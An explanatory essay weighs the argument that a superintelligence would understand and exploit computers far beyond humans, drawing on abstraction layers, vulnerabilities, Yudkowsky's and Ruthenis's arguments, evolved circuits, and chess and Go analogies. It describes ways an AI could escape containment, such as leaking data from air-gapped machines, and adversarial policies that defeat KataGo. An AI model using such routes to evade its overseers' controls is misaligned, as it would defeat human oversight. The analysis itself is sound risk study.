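# Would a superintelligence understand and manipulate technical systems far better than humans? The arguments and the objections

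## How computers are built in layers, and what the dispute is about

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about what a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, could do with computers. Some argue that it would see flaws and possibilities in ordinary machines that no human engineer would find or even recognise. Engineers and others reply that breaking into a computer takes more than intelligence, and that some obstacles limit any reasoner, however intelligent. Much of the disagreement is about how computers work, and in particular how engineers build them in layers and then think about one layer at a time.

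### One keystroke, from the screen down

Suppose someone writing a letter presses the A key and an "a" appears on the screen. The word processor is an application, the top layer and the one most people deal with. Its programmers did not need to know anything about keyboards. The program requests a character from the operating system, which runs the other programs and manages the hardware for them, and gets an "a" back.

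An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives the textbook account of how the "a" got there. The key press interrupts whatever program is running. A short routine saves the character in a buffer, a stretch of memory with room for a fixed number of characters, and the interrupted program resumes. When the word processor makes its request, the operating system passes it the next character from the buffer. Real systems have more stages. The Eclectic Light Company's *An A to Z of keys and keyboards* (2022) describes those on a Mac. The kernel (the core of the operating system) first intercepts certain reserved keys and combinations, such as those involving the power button. Most other key presses go to a program named WindowServer, which tracks which window is in front. It adds the time, translates the key into a standard character code and sends the result to the right application.

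Firmware is the layer below the operating system. The *firmware* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) limits the term to programs and data stored in hardware, typically in read-only memory, that cannot change while the programs run. A keyboard has its own firmware, which repeatedly scans the keys and reports a number for each key pressed. QMK's *How Keys Are Registered, and Interpreted by Computers*, a guide for people who modify their keyboards, gives 4 as the number for the A key. The operating system looks up the 4 in a table for the user's keyboard layout and converts it to an "a", or to a "q" if the layout is French. A USB keyboard sends its message only when the computer requests it, which can be as often as every millisecond (Texas Instruments, 2013). A word processor's programmers could wrongly believe that the keyboard sends messages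 unprompted, and their program would work just as well.

All of these programs, including firmware, are lists of instructions for a processor. The instructions are very simple, such as "add these two numbers" or "copy this number to that place in memory". At this layer the letter "a" is the number 97, or 01100001 in binary, and the processor's makers guarantee only that each instruction will change or move such numbers as the manual describes.

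The processor is made of circuits, and the circuits are made of logic gates, small devices that take in ones and zeros and output a one or a zero. Gates are made of transistors. *Hello, World Below* (Nisan and Schocken, 2005), the opening chapter of a textbook in which students build a whole computer from scratch, stops there "because that's where computer science ends and physics starts".

Each wire in a computer has a voltage that can take any value in a range. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* explains how engineers turn these voltages into digits by choosing two thresholds. A voltage below the lower threshold counts as 0, and a voltage above the upper one counts as 1. Between them is what the course calls the forbidden zone, where a circuit may give a 0, a 1, different answers at different times, or no answer. Heat, neighbouring wires and small differences between chips all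 disturb the voltages, and engineers can't eliminate these disturbances entirely. Designers therefore set stricter limits for each component's output than for the next component's input, so that a 0 can pick up some noise on the way and still count as a 0.

### Why engineers work this way

An abstraction layer is one level of a computer's design (physics, circuits, processor, firmware, operating system, application) that hides the details of the level below. Its designers in effect make a promise to the people working one level up about what it will do. Nisan and Schocken define an abstraction as a statement of what a thing does that leaves out how it does it. *The Grand Tour* (2003), an earlier draft of the same chapter, lists some of these promises: the set of machine commands the hardware will carry out, the services that programs can request from the operating system, and the interface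 through which other software can use an application.

People could not build computers without these layers. Computation Structures' *From Atoms to Amazon*, the closing lecture of an MIT course, gives the example of a circuit that adds two numbers. Designing one from the electrical properties of doped silicon would be miserable work for an engineer, but with working logic gates it is a student exercise. What a layer provides to the one above can also stay the same while the parts that provide it change. The lecturer estimates that one common type of gate has shrunk by ten orders of magnitude in a lifetime, and says a fifty-year-old circuit design would still work with the new gates.

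The size of modern software illustrates the same point. On 1 November 2026, the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of one operating system, had 41,605,120 lines, according to Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). Without blank lines and comments, it had 31,417,938. Someone who read one of those lines every second, without sleeping, would need about a year to finish. By then their knowledge would be badly out of date, since programmers had made 19,671 sets of changes since the previous version alone. No single machine uses all of this code, because much of it supports hardware that any given machine lacks. But the kernel is only one layer, with applications above it and firmware and chips below.

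### How a broken promise becomes a vulnerability

Nisan and Schocken call the hidden details of a component "simply irrelevant" to whoever uses it, which is true as long as the component works as promised. When it doesn't, the details matter a great deal, and a person who knows them can sometimes make the machine do something its designers meant to prevent. A flaw that allows this is called a vulnerability.

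Suppose a clinic runs a booking program that asks patients for their names. The programmer set aside room in memory for 20 letters but forgot to make the program check the name's length. The next place in memory holds a number that records whether the person is a member of staff, where 0 means no and anything else means yes. A patient enters a name with 21 letters. The first 20 fill the space, and the last one overwrites the 0. Computers store each letter as a number other than 0, so from then on the program treats the patient as staff.

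Nothing below the application malfunctioned. The processor copied 21 numbers into 21 consecutive places, as its instructions required. The error was in the program, because the programmer had assumed, without noticing, that every name would fit into the space set aside for it. The keyboard buffer in the MIT lecture has a similar limit, but its designers planned for it. Once the buffer is full, the operating system discards further characters, and many systems beep.

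The booking program also has something in common with the forbidden zone between 0 and 1. In both cases the designers' guarantee covers proper inputs only. The circuit designers know exactly where their guarantee stops, and they arrange matters so that voltages stay out of the gap. Nobody at the clinic ever wrote down what should happen to a name with 21 letters, so nobody knew there was a gap. (Even formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program or circuit meets a written specification, can cover only what someone thought to write.)

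Such flaws can occur at any level. IEEE, the international engineers' association, uses the word "vulnerability" for flaws in hardware, firmware, operating systems and applications, and in the procedures of the organisations that run them. A few lie beneath all software, such as Rowhammer, a flaw in memory chips in which repeatedly accessing some cells changes the contents of nearby cells.

Three more terms recur in the dispute. An exploit is a working use of one or more vulnerabilities. It can be a program, a piece of data or a series of commands, according to the definition at EPFL, the Swiss technical university. At the clinic, the exploit is just the long name.

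The attack surface is all the parts of a system that an outsider's input can reach. NIST's *attack surface* entry also counts the points where an attacker could extract data. The box for the patient's name is part of the clinic's attack surface. If a second program in the back office has the same flaw but accepts names only from a list that the staff type in, the vulnerability still exists, but a patient can't reach it.

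A side channel is a physical effect of computing, such as timing, heat or noise, that carries information the designers did not mean to reveal. Suppose the booking program checks a password letter by letter and stops at the first wrong one. A guess that begins correctly then takes slightly longer to fail, and the delay reveals part of the password even though every answer the program returned was correct. NIST's *side channel* entry mentions running time, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions, and lists cryptographic keys among the usual targets. Side channels pose a problem for layered design that the long name does not, because the promise between two layers normally covers which answer comes back, but seldom how long it takes or how much current the chip draws in the meantime.

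### What superintelligence means

"Superintelligence" usually means an intellect that performs far better than humans in virtually every domain of interest, a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it is good at only one thing. The definition does not specify how much better than humans a superintelligence would be. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* treats this question separately from how easily anyone could reach such a level, and notes that views on both vary.

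*Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his three forms of superintelligence as speed (faster thinking), collective (more minds) and quality (better thinking). A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. At a thousand times human speed, that year with the Linux kernel would take less than nine hours. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, such as a thousand copies of one system, and does best at work that splits into parts. A thousand copies could each take a thousandth of the kernel and finish in the same nine hours, but a flaw that arises only when two distant pieces of code interact would not fall within any one copy's share. The copies would have to compare notes to find it.

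A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are. With computers, an obvious candidate for such work is keeping the application, the firmware and the circuits in mind at once and seeing what a detail of one implies for another. Engineers invented layers so that people would not have to do this. Greater speed and numbers mostly produce more of the work that people already do, although with enough of both, the difference might be hard to see from outside. The argument about unrecognisable discoveries therefore depends most on quality. One system could have all three advantages.

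### Three claims in one

The statement that a superintelligence would understand and manipulate technical systems far better than humans contains at least three claims, and evidence for one may do little to support the others.

One claim is that a superintelligence would understand a machine better than its makers do. This claim is stronger if "its makers" means all the specialists together rather than any one of them. No individual understands a modern computer from the application down to the physics, so a superintelligence with only a competent grasp of every layer could surpass any individual through breadth alone. It would be much harder to surpass every specialist on the layer where they have spent a career.

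Another claim is that the system would find actions that humans could not foresee. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in some domain when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds and cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. For example, a strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice in its choice of moves during a game, but the novice can be quite sure that it will not knock the board over. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, from an online reference work on AI alignment, adds a stronger form, in which people do not know all the rules of the domain and might fail to recognise the solution even if it were described to them in advance.

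The remaining claim is that these actions would work on real targets. According to IEEE's account of vulnerabilities, a vulnerability does harm only if someone has both the ability to exploit it and a way to reach it.

A person can consistently accept the claim about understanding and deny the one about results. Imagine an analyst who knows the design of the clinic's program completely, including the missing check. If the clinic's computer has no connection to the outside, the analyst can't use this knowledge from a distance. If the clinic runs a slightly different version, in which some harmless item sits next to the name in memory, the long name garbles that item and the program still treats the person as a patient. The analyst understands the design perfectly in both cases, but lacks access in the first and a fact about this particular computer in the second. Much of the dispute is about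 whether a superintelligence could get such access and facts by being clever.

Someone can also manipulate a system without understanding it. NIST's definitions of a vulnerability allow for a weakness that someone triggers by accident, and a patient with a 21-letter name could acquire staff privileges while knowing nothing about memory. The result doesn't have to be a surprise, either. Programmers have known about missing length checks for decades, and any of them could have predicted this kind of flaw, though perhaps not where it would occur.

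The large-gap view is that a superintelligence would understand and manipulate technical systems far better than humans can, which covers all three claims. The engineering objection, which mainly concerns results, is that a successful attack needs access, exact knowledge of the target and favourable conditions, and intelligence alone does not supply these. The limits objection is that limited computation, missing information and the need for experiments would restrict what any reasoner, including a superintelligence, could understand and do.

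## The case that a superintelligence would understand machines far better than we do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, made most of the argument for the large-gap view in pieces written over about 25 years. He argues that people have no sense for code comparable to sight, so they can understand a large machine only by simplifying it. The machine can do things that their simplified picture leaves out. Some of these things involve several layers at once, so people who think about one layer at a time are unlikely to look for them. A superintelligence need not lack a sense for code, so it would see possibilities that people miss.

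### A sense for code

*What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) describes how a person reads a program that plays tic-tac-toe. The reader goes through it line by line, works out what each line would do, and assembles an argument that the whole program plays the game. The argument can be wrong, in which case the program has a bug. Unless the program is very small, the reader loses track of how its lines relate to the whole and starts reasoning about what the code is supposed to do. A reader could easily miss the lack of a length check in the clinic's booking program this way, because the line was supposed to store a name and it does.

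People see a cup without having to deduce it from patches of brightness, because the visual system does that processing for them. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes the stages. The eye has about 105 million light-sensitive cells, but the optic nerve has only about a million fibres, so the retina has to condense what it receives. Its first layer turns brightness into contrasts between a point and its surroundings. Later cells respond to edges and movement, areas of the brain pick out orientation, colour and depth, and further areas recognise objects. In nonhuman primates, about half of the neocortex is used only for vision. Humans did not evolve anything similar for computer programs, which people have been writing for less than a century.

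A codic cortex would do for code what the visual cortex does for light. At the lowest level it would detect small features, such as a line that uses a memory address without checking that the address is valid, or an earlier line that guarantees it is. From these it would build middle-sized features, such as a search through possible moves, and then large ones, such as whether the program divides cleanly into independent parts. An AI with this module would see the whole program at all these levels at once, up to the limit of its working memory. Yudkowsky stresses that the module would only perceive code. The rest of the mind would write code and decide what to use it for, just as people see that a knife has a sharp edge before they think of cutting with it.

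Yudkowsky suggests that such a module could run each line on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, then use the pattern of results to represent what the line does. In the clinic example, some of the random names would have more than 20 letters, so the module would record overwriting the staff number as a property of that line. Programmers already test software with random inputs, but they get a list of crashes, whereas in Yudkowsky's proposal the results would become part of how the system perceives the line.

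It is harder to say how much people lose by lacking this sense. Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, has no chess cortex. By Yudkowsky's account, he formed very powerful concepts on top of an ordinary visual cortex. Deep Blue had no sense for chess either, since it examined boards one at a time and did not notice features that recurred across them. So neither the best human player nor the machine that beat him needed a special sense for chess. A codic cortex would be one route to a superhuman understanding of code, but the argument for a large gap doesn't depend on it being the only one.

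### The Fibonacci test

In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky uses colour vision to introduce a test of whether a system really perceives code. Natural light varies in three main ways: from bright to dark, from yellow sunlight to blue shade, and from the red of a low sun to the whiter light of midday. The human eye has three kinds of colour receptor, which is too few to tell all natural surfaces apart, because the light they reflect varies in five to seven ways. But three is exactly enough to correct for the lighting, so that a surface looks the same colour at noon and at sunset. Yudkowsky takes this finding from the psychologist Roger Shepard and concludes more generally that senses exist to detect what stays the same when the view changes. Someone who tilts a chess pawn still sees the same pawn, although every cell in the retina may be receiving different light.

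For code, Yudkowsky's equivalent of the pawn is the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. An iterative program starts with 0 and 1 and keeps adding the last two numbers. It reaches 55, the tenth number after the initial 0, in nine additions. A recursive program works backwards from the definition. To get the tenth number it computes the ninth and the eighth, to get the ninth it computes the eighth again and the seventh, and so on down to 0 and 1. Because of this repetition, it needs 88 additions. The two programs have little in common line by line, and Yudkowsky asks what features a system would have to extract to perceive them as "the same piece of code" seen from two angles.

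A system that passed this test would immediately understand what programmers work out with some effort, but it might still miss vulnerabilities. The two programs give the same answers but take different amounts of time, and a side channel can reveal that difference. An attacker would need to see the programs as the same when comparing their answers and different when comparing their timing.

Yudkowsky expected a sense for code to be hard to build, and ranked it the most difficult of three he considered for an early AI (the others were for billiard balls and a Go board). This was partly because most human-written code is fragile. A small random change usually makes it crash, whereas vision builds up its features through stages that tolerate small changes. He also warned that a module which handled every possible program equally well would probably be extracting the wrong information. Human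 vision works only on the orderly scenes that people encounter, and fails on random dots. A similar restriction would be a problem for an attacker, because an exploit often puts a program into a state that its programmers never imagined, and a sense trained on orderly code might work poorly there.

*Sensory modality for code*, a later forum post, tries to extend the design. It proposes replacing groups of lines with boxes labelled by what the lines do, then replacing groups of boxes with larger boxes. A shorter description of some code is easy to produce, but the labels must describe only the code's function, not its form, and the author could not say how a program would find such a description.

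### Why people have to simplify

People get by without a sense for code by ignoring most of what could happen in a machine. They have to, because there are too many possible interactions to check. A system with n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 1,000 components make 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples that might interact. An engineer who spent one second on each, without sleeping, would need just under six days for the pairs and more than five years for the triples. Doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the pairs and multiplies the triples by about eight, and a real computer has far more than 1,000 components.

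Engineers usually deal with this by dividing a system into modules and layers. Suppose they divide the 1,000 components into 50 modules of 20 and allow the modules to affect one another only through defined connections. Each module contains 190 pairs of components, which makes 9,500 in all, and there are 1,225 pairs of modules. The engineers now have 10,725 things to check, about 2 per cent of the original number, because they no longer check the 490,000 pairs of components that are in different modules. They assume that these pairs interact only through the defined connections, and if that is false for even one pair, they have no reason to look for the flaw there.

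Engineers would accept most of this, but the same arithmetic applies to a superintelligence. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten components out of 1,000, and a machine that checked a billion of them every second would need more than eight million years. Most of these combinations do nothing interesting, so any mind, however fast, has to skip nearly all of them to find the few that matter. The need to simplify therefore supports the large-gap view only if a superintelligence would be much better than people at choosing what to leave out. A codic cortex, or something equivalent, would have to provide that ability.

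### Rich domains

How much people lose by simplifying depends on which possibilities they leave out. Yudkowsky calls a field of action a rich domain, relative to human intelligence, if it is too large and irregular for people to find all the best strategies, and if its known rules don't let people easily prove that a certain event is impossible or a certain goal is out of reach.

Tic-tac-toe on paper meets neither condition. It has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, anyone can learn to play it perfectly, and even a superintelligence could only draw against a perfect player. Chess, taken purely as a set of rules, meets the first condition but largely fails the second. Nobody can search the whole game, yet a beginner can prove that a bishop starting on a white square will never reach a black one.

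Computers and chess both follow rules, but a computer and a chessboard are also physical objects. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a chess game in a real room besides playing well, such as annoying the opponent, switching pieces when nobody is looking and bribing the referee. One of the stranger examples is a chess computer making badly designed circuits act as a radio to get onto the internet. The general claim is that almost all real problems are rich, or could be "so far as we know", because most things in the world are connected to many others.

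A domain can count as rich because nobody has proved that something is impossible, even if it is. Arbital gives the example of a pebble thrown on Earth, which has a gravitational influence on the Moon, though presumably no AI could isolate an effect of the throw that it could control. Parts of a computer affect one another in this way all the time, for instance when a busy chip warms the one beside it. The large-gap view requires effects that somebody can control, and a domain can be rich but have few of them.

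In a rich domain, an agent may be cognitively uncontainable, meaning that people can't foresee all its strategies. Yudkowsky describes two ways for this to happen. The familiar one is superior skill. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. The other way is to search where people find it difficult to search, which could let an agent surprise people even if it is less competent than they are overall. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things fit this second description. Surprise alone is therefore weak evidence that a system is smart.

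Strong cognitive uncontainability means that people would not recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it. They would lack the necessary knowledge, and more thought might not supply it. Someone from the eleventh century would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house. Rowhammer comes close to being an example in computing. Before researchers described it publicly in 2014, most security specialists would probably have seen nothing dangerous in a program that only read its own memory over and over.

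### Attacks that look harmless within each layer

Rowhammer also illustrates the last step in the argument. The operating system allows a program to read its own memory as often as it likes, and each read is ordinary under the memory chip's specification. Only someone who knows both what many reads do to the neighbouring cells and what the operating system keeps in those cells can see the danger.

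*Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, a collection of short posts about AI, develops this into a general argument. It starts by quoting a passage from *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Gwern contrasts two ways of studying a program. A mathematician might translate the program into more and more abstract versions until it is obviously correct, while a hacker would rather translate it into its most concrete form and search there for a path that breaks it.

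Gwern also gives a reason to expect such paths to exist, because the high-level properties people rely on don't exist at the lower levels. At the clinic, being a member of staff involves contracts and responsibilities, but the computer's memory represents it as a number other than 0. Nothing about the number makes it a permission, and whatever changes the number changes the permission. People who try to finish video games in record time exploit the same fact, because a wall in a game is also just numbers in memory, and with the right numbers a character can end up on the other side.

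Ruthenis applies the contrast to much more than programs, including human minds, governments and living cells. People with the mathematician's mindset treat each layer as roughly sound and try to secure it on its own terms, a job they could in principle finish. They expect a superintelligence to perform extremely well within each layer. People with the hacker's mindset assume that every layer leaks, and that the tools for patching the leaks do too, so they expect a superintelligence to move between layers along routes that people can't picture.

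The post's example is a way to get data out of a computer that has no network connection, by varying the behaviour of its hard drive so that a nearby microphone picks up the difference. Putting a microphone beside a computer is not an attack on its hardware in any usual sense, and changing the speed of a hard drive is not an attack on its software, so someone who reviewed either action separately would see only pointless activity. Ruthenis concludes that it is "near straight-up impossible" for anyone short of a superintelligence to secure a complicated system against a superintelligent attacker.

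Ruthenis's conclusion goes well beyond the passage from Gwern. Gwern writes that such back doors must exist "unless carefully engineered away", so careful engineers might be able to remove them. Ruthenis needs the stronger claim that people could never remove enough, and supports it mainly by saying that the attack surface has too many dimensions for people to reason about. The post also concedes that any plot against one layer has to start from some other layer, so a sufficiently thorough mathematician could in principle foresee it and defend against it. The remaining claim is that people will keep checking one layer at a time out of habit, even after somebody tells them not to.

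The hard drive attack is a good example of an attack across layers, but it gives the conclusion only limited support. Human researchers worked it out, so it was not beyond human imagination. An attacker must also already have software running on the isolated computer and a microphone within range.

In a 2026 post in the same collection, about what current AI methods can lead to, Ruthenis grants that they could produce "unboundedly superhuman hacking", possibly enough for a global disaster. But Ruthenis still calls the pinnacle of hacking "just not that scary", because it would not end the world.

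### Two circuits that nobody designed

Gwern remarks that search processes that use no theory of the system can be very good at surprising people in the long run. They don't benefit from human understanding of the system, but they also aren't misled by giving it too much weight. The best-known examples are two experiments with electronic circuits, which advocates of the large-gap view have cited for years. In both, a computer started with random designs, tested them on real hardware, kept the better ones, combined and slightly altered them, and tested again.

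Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described the first in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). The goal was a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one, and output a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. Thompson used a chip that can be rewired by loading a new string of bits, and confined the designs to a 10-by-10 block of cells in one corner. An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock, a regular pulse against which it can time the tone, but Thompson did not. The cells reacted in billionths of a second, which was far too fast to suit them to timing the tones.

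After a few thousand generations of 50 designs each, the circuit worked almost perfectly. To find out how, Thompson held cells at a fixed value one after another. Most of the 100 cells made no difference. Of those that did, a few had no wired connection through which they could affect the output. They presumably acted through physical effects, such as interference between neighbouring cells or small disturbances in the power supply. Digital designers suppress such effects, but Thompson had not instructed his search to do so, and it used whatever physical behaviour the silicon had. Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later explained much, but not all, of how the circuit worked.

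The second experiment is in *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), by Jon Bird and Layzell. They wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own, and let the search connect a set of transistors in different ways through electronic switches. One of the resulting circuits produced a suitable signal by acting as a radio receiver instead. It used the metal tracks of the circuit board as an aerial, picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them. The scoring rule measured the output and did not require the signal to originate in the circuit.

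Both results support the large-gap view. A process with no understanding found and used effects that were missing from the engineers' model of their own equipment. An engineer who saw the bits of Thompson's design before it was tested could not have recognised it as a working solution. This is about as close as an experiment has come to strong cognitive uncontainability. If blind search can do this, a mind that deliberately looked for such effects ought to do much more.

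These experiments also support the engineering objection. Thompson's circuit worked less well when he moved it to a different part of the same chip, and it did not transfer reliably to other chips of the same model, because they differ in small physical details that digital designs ignore. Bird and Layzell's receiver needed the computers that happened to be around it. Both searches succeeded by testing design after design on the actual device, with well over 100,000 tests in Thompson's case. An attacker usually can't do that to somebody else's machine. Even with a perfect theory of silicon, a superintelligence would still have to learn how one chip differs from the next, because manuals don't contain that information.

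### The argument as of 2025

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) turn the ideas about rich domains into a rule of thumb that the less people understand the rules governing something, the more ways a smarter opponent will have to surprise them. They apply it most strongly to biology and the human brain. They are not very worried about physics, where they think it conceivable that no great undiscovered superweapons are within an AI's practical reach.

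By this rule, computers should hold fewer surprises than brains, since people wrote the rules that computers follow. The book's discussion of biology answers this. Scientists know the physical laws that govern living matter but can't see all their consequences, just as someone can know the rules of chess and still lose. The same is true of computers, although people can at least take them apart, read their designs and change them.

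Yudkowsky and Soares make their case about computers through an imaginary quiz show. The host asks whether a superintelligence could work out a cryptographic key by filming a computer's power light. A sceptic says it obviously could not, and a contestant who knows computer security puts the chance at 10 per cent for any given system. The host replies that human researchers have already done it. Another question is whether a computer could communicate with the outside after someone had removed its Wi-Fi, speakers, microphones and hard drives. It could, by using its memory in patterns that give off radio signals nearby phones can receive.

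This argument is hard to fault as a claim about ability. A superintelligence could do whatever human researchers have done, so their results set a minimum. The quiz also suggests that a confident "obviously not" is weak evidence in this field, though the authors chose the questions, and a fair sample would include tricks that people thought might work but didn't. The conditions also matter. According to a footnote in the book, the researchers who recovered a key this way needed the phone to use the key continuously for about an hour, and the method relies on a camera modified to measure the light millions of times a second.

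The book supports its wider claim with a prediction Yudkowsky sketched in 2006 and published in 2008, that a superintelligence could work out how certain well-chosen proteins fold. Critics replied that this might require quantum computers or a very long series of experiments. Between 2018 and 2022, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold programs, which were nowhere near superintelligent, solved the problem for almost all biological proteins. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a problem can look very hard mainly because it is hard for humans. They consider whether the prediction was lucky, and answer that the actual results went well beyond it. This is still only one case, and AlphaFold learned from many thousands of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

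### Which premises are observations and which are extrapolations

Some steps in the argument are observations or simple arithmetic. Humans have no evolved sense for code, and the numbers of pairs and triples can simply be calculated. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that cross layers. The circuits from Thompson's experiments, and from Bird and Layzell's, used physical effects that their designers had not planned for.

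Some mind might have a sense for code good enough to pick out the few interactions that matter in a machine with billions of parts, but this is an extrapolation. Yudkowsky sketched such a sense and proposed a test for it, but he had no system that passed. AI systems have since become very good at finding flaws in software, although nobody built into them the module he proposed, a "codic cortex". The idea of superhuman perception of code may therefore be right even if the module is unnecessary.

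Ruthenis's claim that any complicated system would have a hole a superintelligence could use is also an extrapolation from the holes people have found so far. Those discoveries are evidence that such holes are common, but they are equally evidence that people can find them. They don't show how many are left or how many of those an outsider could reach. Direct evidence of discoveries that humans could not even recognise is almost impossible to get in advance, since anyone who could point to one would have recognised it. Thompson's circuit is the nearest example, but people were able to recognise it by switching it on.

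Thompson's search tested one chip more than 100,000 times. The largest extrapolation in the large-gap view is that a superintelligence could learn about its target with far fewer tests, using theory, published designs and whatever it could observe from outside. That may well be true, but neither of the circuit experiments measured how many tests could be replaced by understanding.

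## The analogies used to convey the size of the gap

Nobody has a superintelligence to measure, so writers on both sides compare pairs of real or imagined minds. Depending on the comparison, the stronger side has more knowledge, more skill, more time or a better body. Intelligence provides some of these advantages more readily than others, so it matters which one explains the gap in each analogy.

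### The air conditioner in the eleventh century

Yudkowsky's example of strong cognitive uncontainability is an eleventh-century householder who can't make sense of a sketch of an air conditioner. The householder would understand a plan to run cold river water over surfaces near the house, but would not understand the sketch unless somebody explained it or switched the machine on. They would see only a box with a loop of pipe in it, because they don't know that a gas gets hotter when compressed and colder when it expands. An air conditioner uses this to move heat from a cool room into warmer air outside.

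The example shows that a plan can depend on a fact the observer lacks. But people in the eleventh century were presumably about as intelligent as people are now. They lacked the results of some eight centuries of later experiments. A superintelligence could open up a similar gap only by discovering facts of that kind, and we can't tell from the comparison how many experiments it would need.

It is also unclear whether modern physics leaves gaps of this kind in machines that people built themselves. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a superintelligence might refine the known laws of physics but very probably would not overturn them, so its inventions may look familiar. Its main example is energy. Any energy industry has to draw on the Sun, the Earth or the Moon, and thermodynamics limits the efficiency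 of every heat engine. The essay predicts that humans would have at least considered anything a superintelligence built.

A commenter on *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, a post about extraordinary human feats, questions the premise and would not be shocked if the laws of thermodynamics turned out to be artefacts of human models. They may be, but a computer chip works at ordinary temperatures and energies, where physicists have tested their theories most thoroughly. They would have had to miss an unknown law that mattered there in a great many measurements.

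Energy is a convenient example for the essay, though, because it obeys a conservation law, while nothing in physics prevents the 0 that marks a patient at the clinic from becoming a 1. The likely gaps in our understanding of computers are therefore unnoticed consequences of known laws. Rowhammer was one, and once researchers had published it, other specialists could follow the explanation and repeat the test. The eleventh-century householder would have needed a long course in physics first. Computers probably do hold surprises, but an engineer could understand most of them fairly quickly after somebody pointed them out, though that does little to help anyone who has to defend a computer before then.

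### The chess novice and the engine

A novice playing a strong chess engine can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. Both players have the same information, so the difference between them is entirely skill.

Chess players measure differences in skill with Elo ratings. If D is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

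E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. For D = 800, the power of ten is 10^(−2), or 0.01, so E = 1/1.01, which is about 0.99. The weaker player can expect roughly one point from a hundred games, perhaps in the form of two draws. The formula also implies that E/(1 − E) = 10^(D/400), so each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' scores by ten.

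The Effective Altruism Forum essay puts the Elo rating of AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind revealed in 2017, at about 3,500 and that of a typical grandmaster at about 2,500. With a 1,000-point gap, the grandmaster would score about one point in 317 games. AlphaZero reached its level in less than 24 hours of training, without studying any human games. The author would bet their life savings that AlphaZero could win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day, won one.

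Chess is unusual, however, because both players see the whole board and the rules list everything a piece can do. Someone attacking a distant computer sees very little of it, but can also act outside the rules, like the chess player in Arbital's list who bribes the referee. The stronger player therefore has more options and less information than in chess, and the analogy can't show which matters more.

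The engine's advantage also depends on both sides starting with equal material. The essay estimates that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points, and that AlphaZero without its queen would therefore play at an effective rating of 1,500 and lose reliably to a grandmaster. This estimate is inferred from ratings rather than tested in a match, and ratings come from games that start with equal material, so it may be very inaccurate.

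In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms, so the organisers gave Shin a two-stone handicap and extra time to make the chances roughly equal. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's report of the last game, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), says that Shin had five hours, KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, and the two stones put Shin 18.5 points ahead at the start. He won the match 2–1. Three games are a small sample, but they suggest that a modest head start can make up for a gap that looks hopeless in an even game. The owner of a computer usually has some head start over an attacker, such as being able to unplug it.

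A further objection is that AlphaZero mostly confirmed what people already believed about chess. It rediscovered openings that humans had played for centuries. DeepMind's researchers found many human concepts in its network, such as the balance of material, and many more quantities they could not interpret. Experts can see the point of most of its moves. According to the essay, it mainly taught human players to push the pawn at the edge of the board a little more often and to be less afraid of sacrificing pawns to restrict the opponent.

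One reply to the essay is that how much a program surprises people depends on the game. A perfect tic-tac-toe program plays exactly as people expect, AlphaZero surprised chess players somewhat, and the best Go programs surprised Go players more. Go Magic also credits AI with a major influence on how Shin plays. If surprises grow with the richness of the domain, chess is a poor guide to computers, which are richer than any board game. However, the evidence for this trend comes from only three games.

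### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo has also lost to opponents that hardly know how to play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat it. The programs played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network to see how it would respond to any position.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, but this worked only when KataGo did little or no searching ahead. The researchers blocked that trick and trained another attacker, using about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. This one lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It lost to human amateurs, but won 97.3 per cent of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best humans. With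 ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its chances typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

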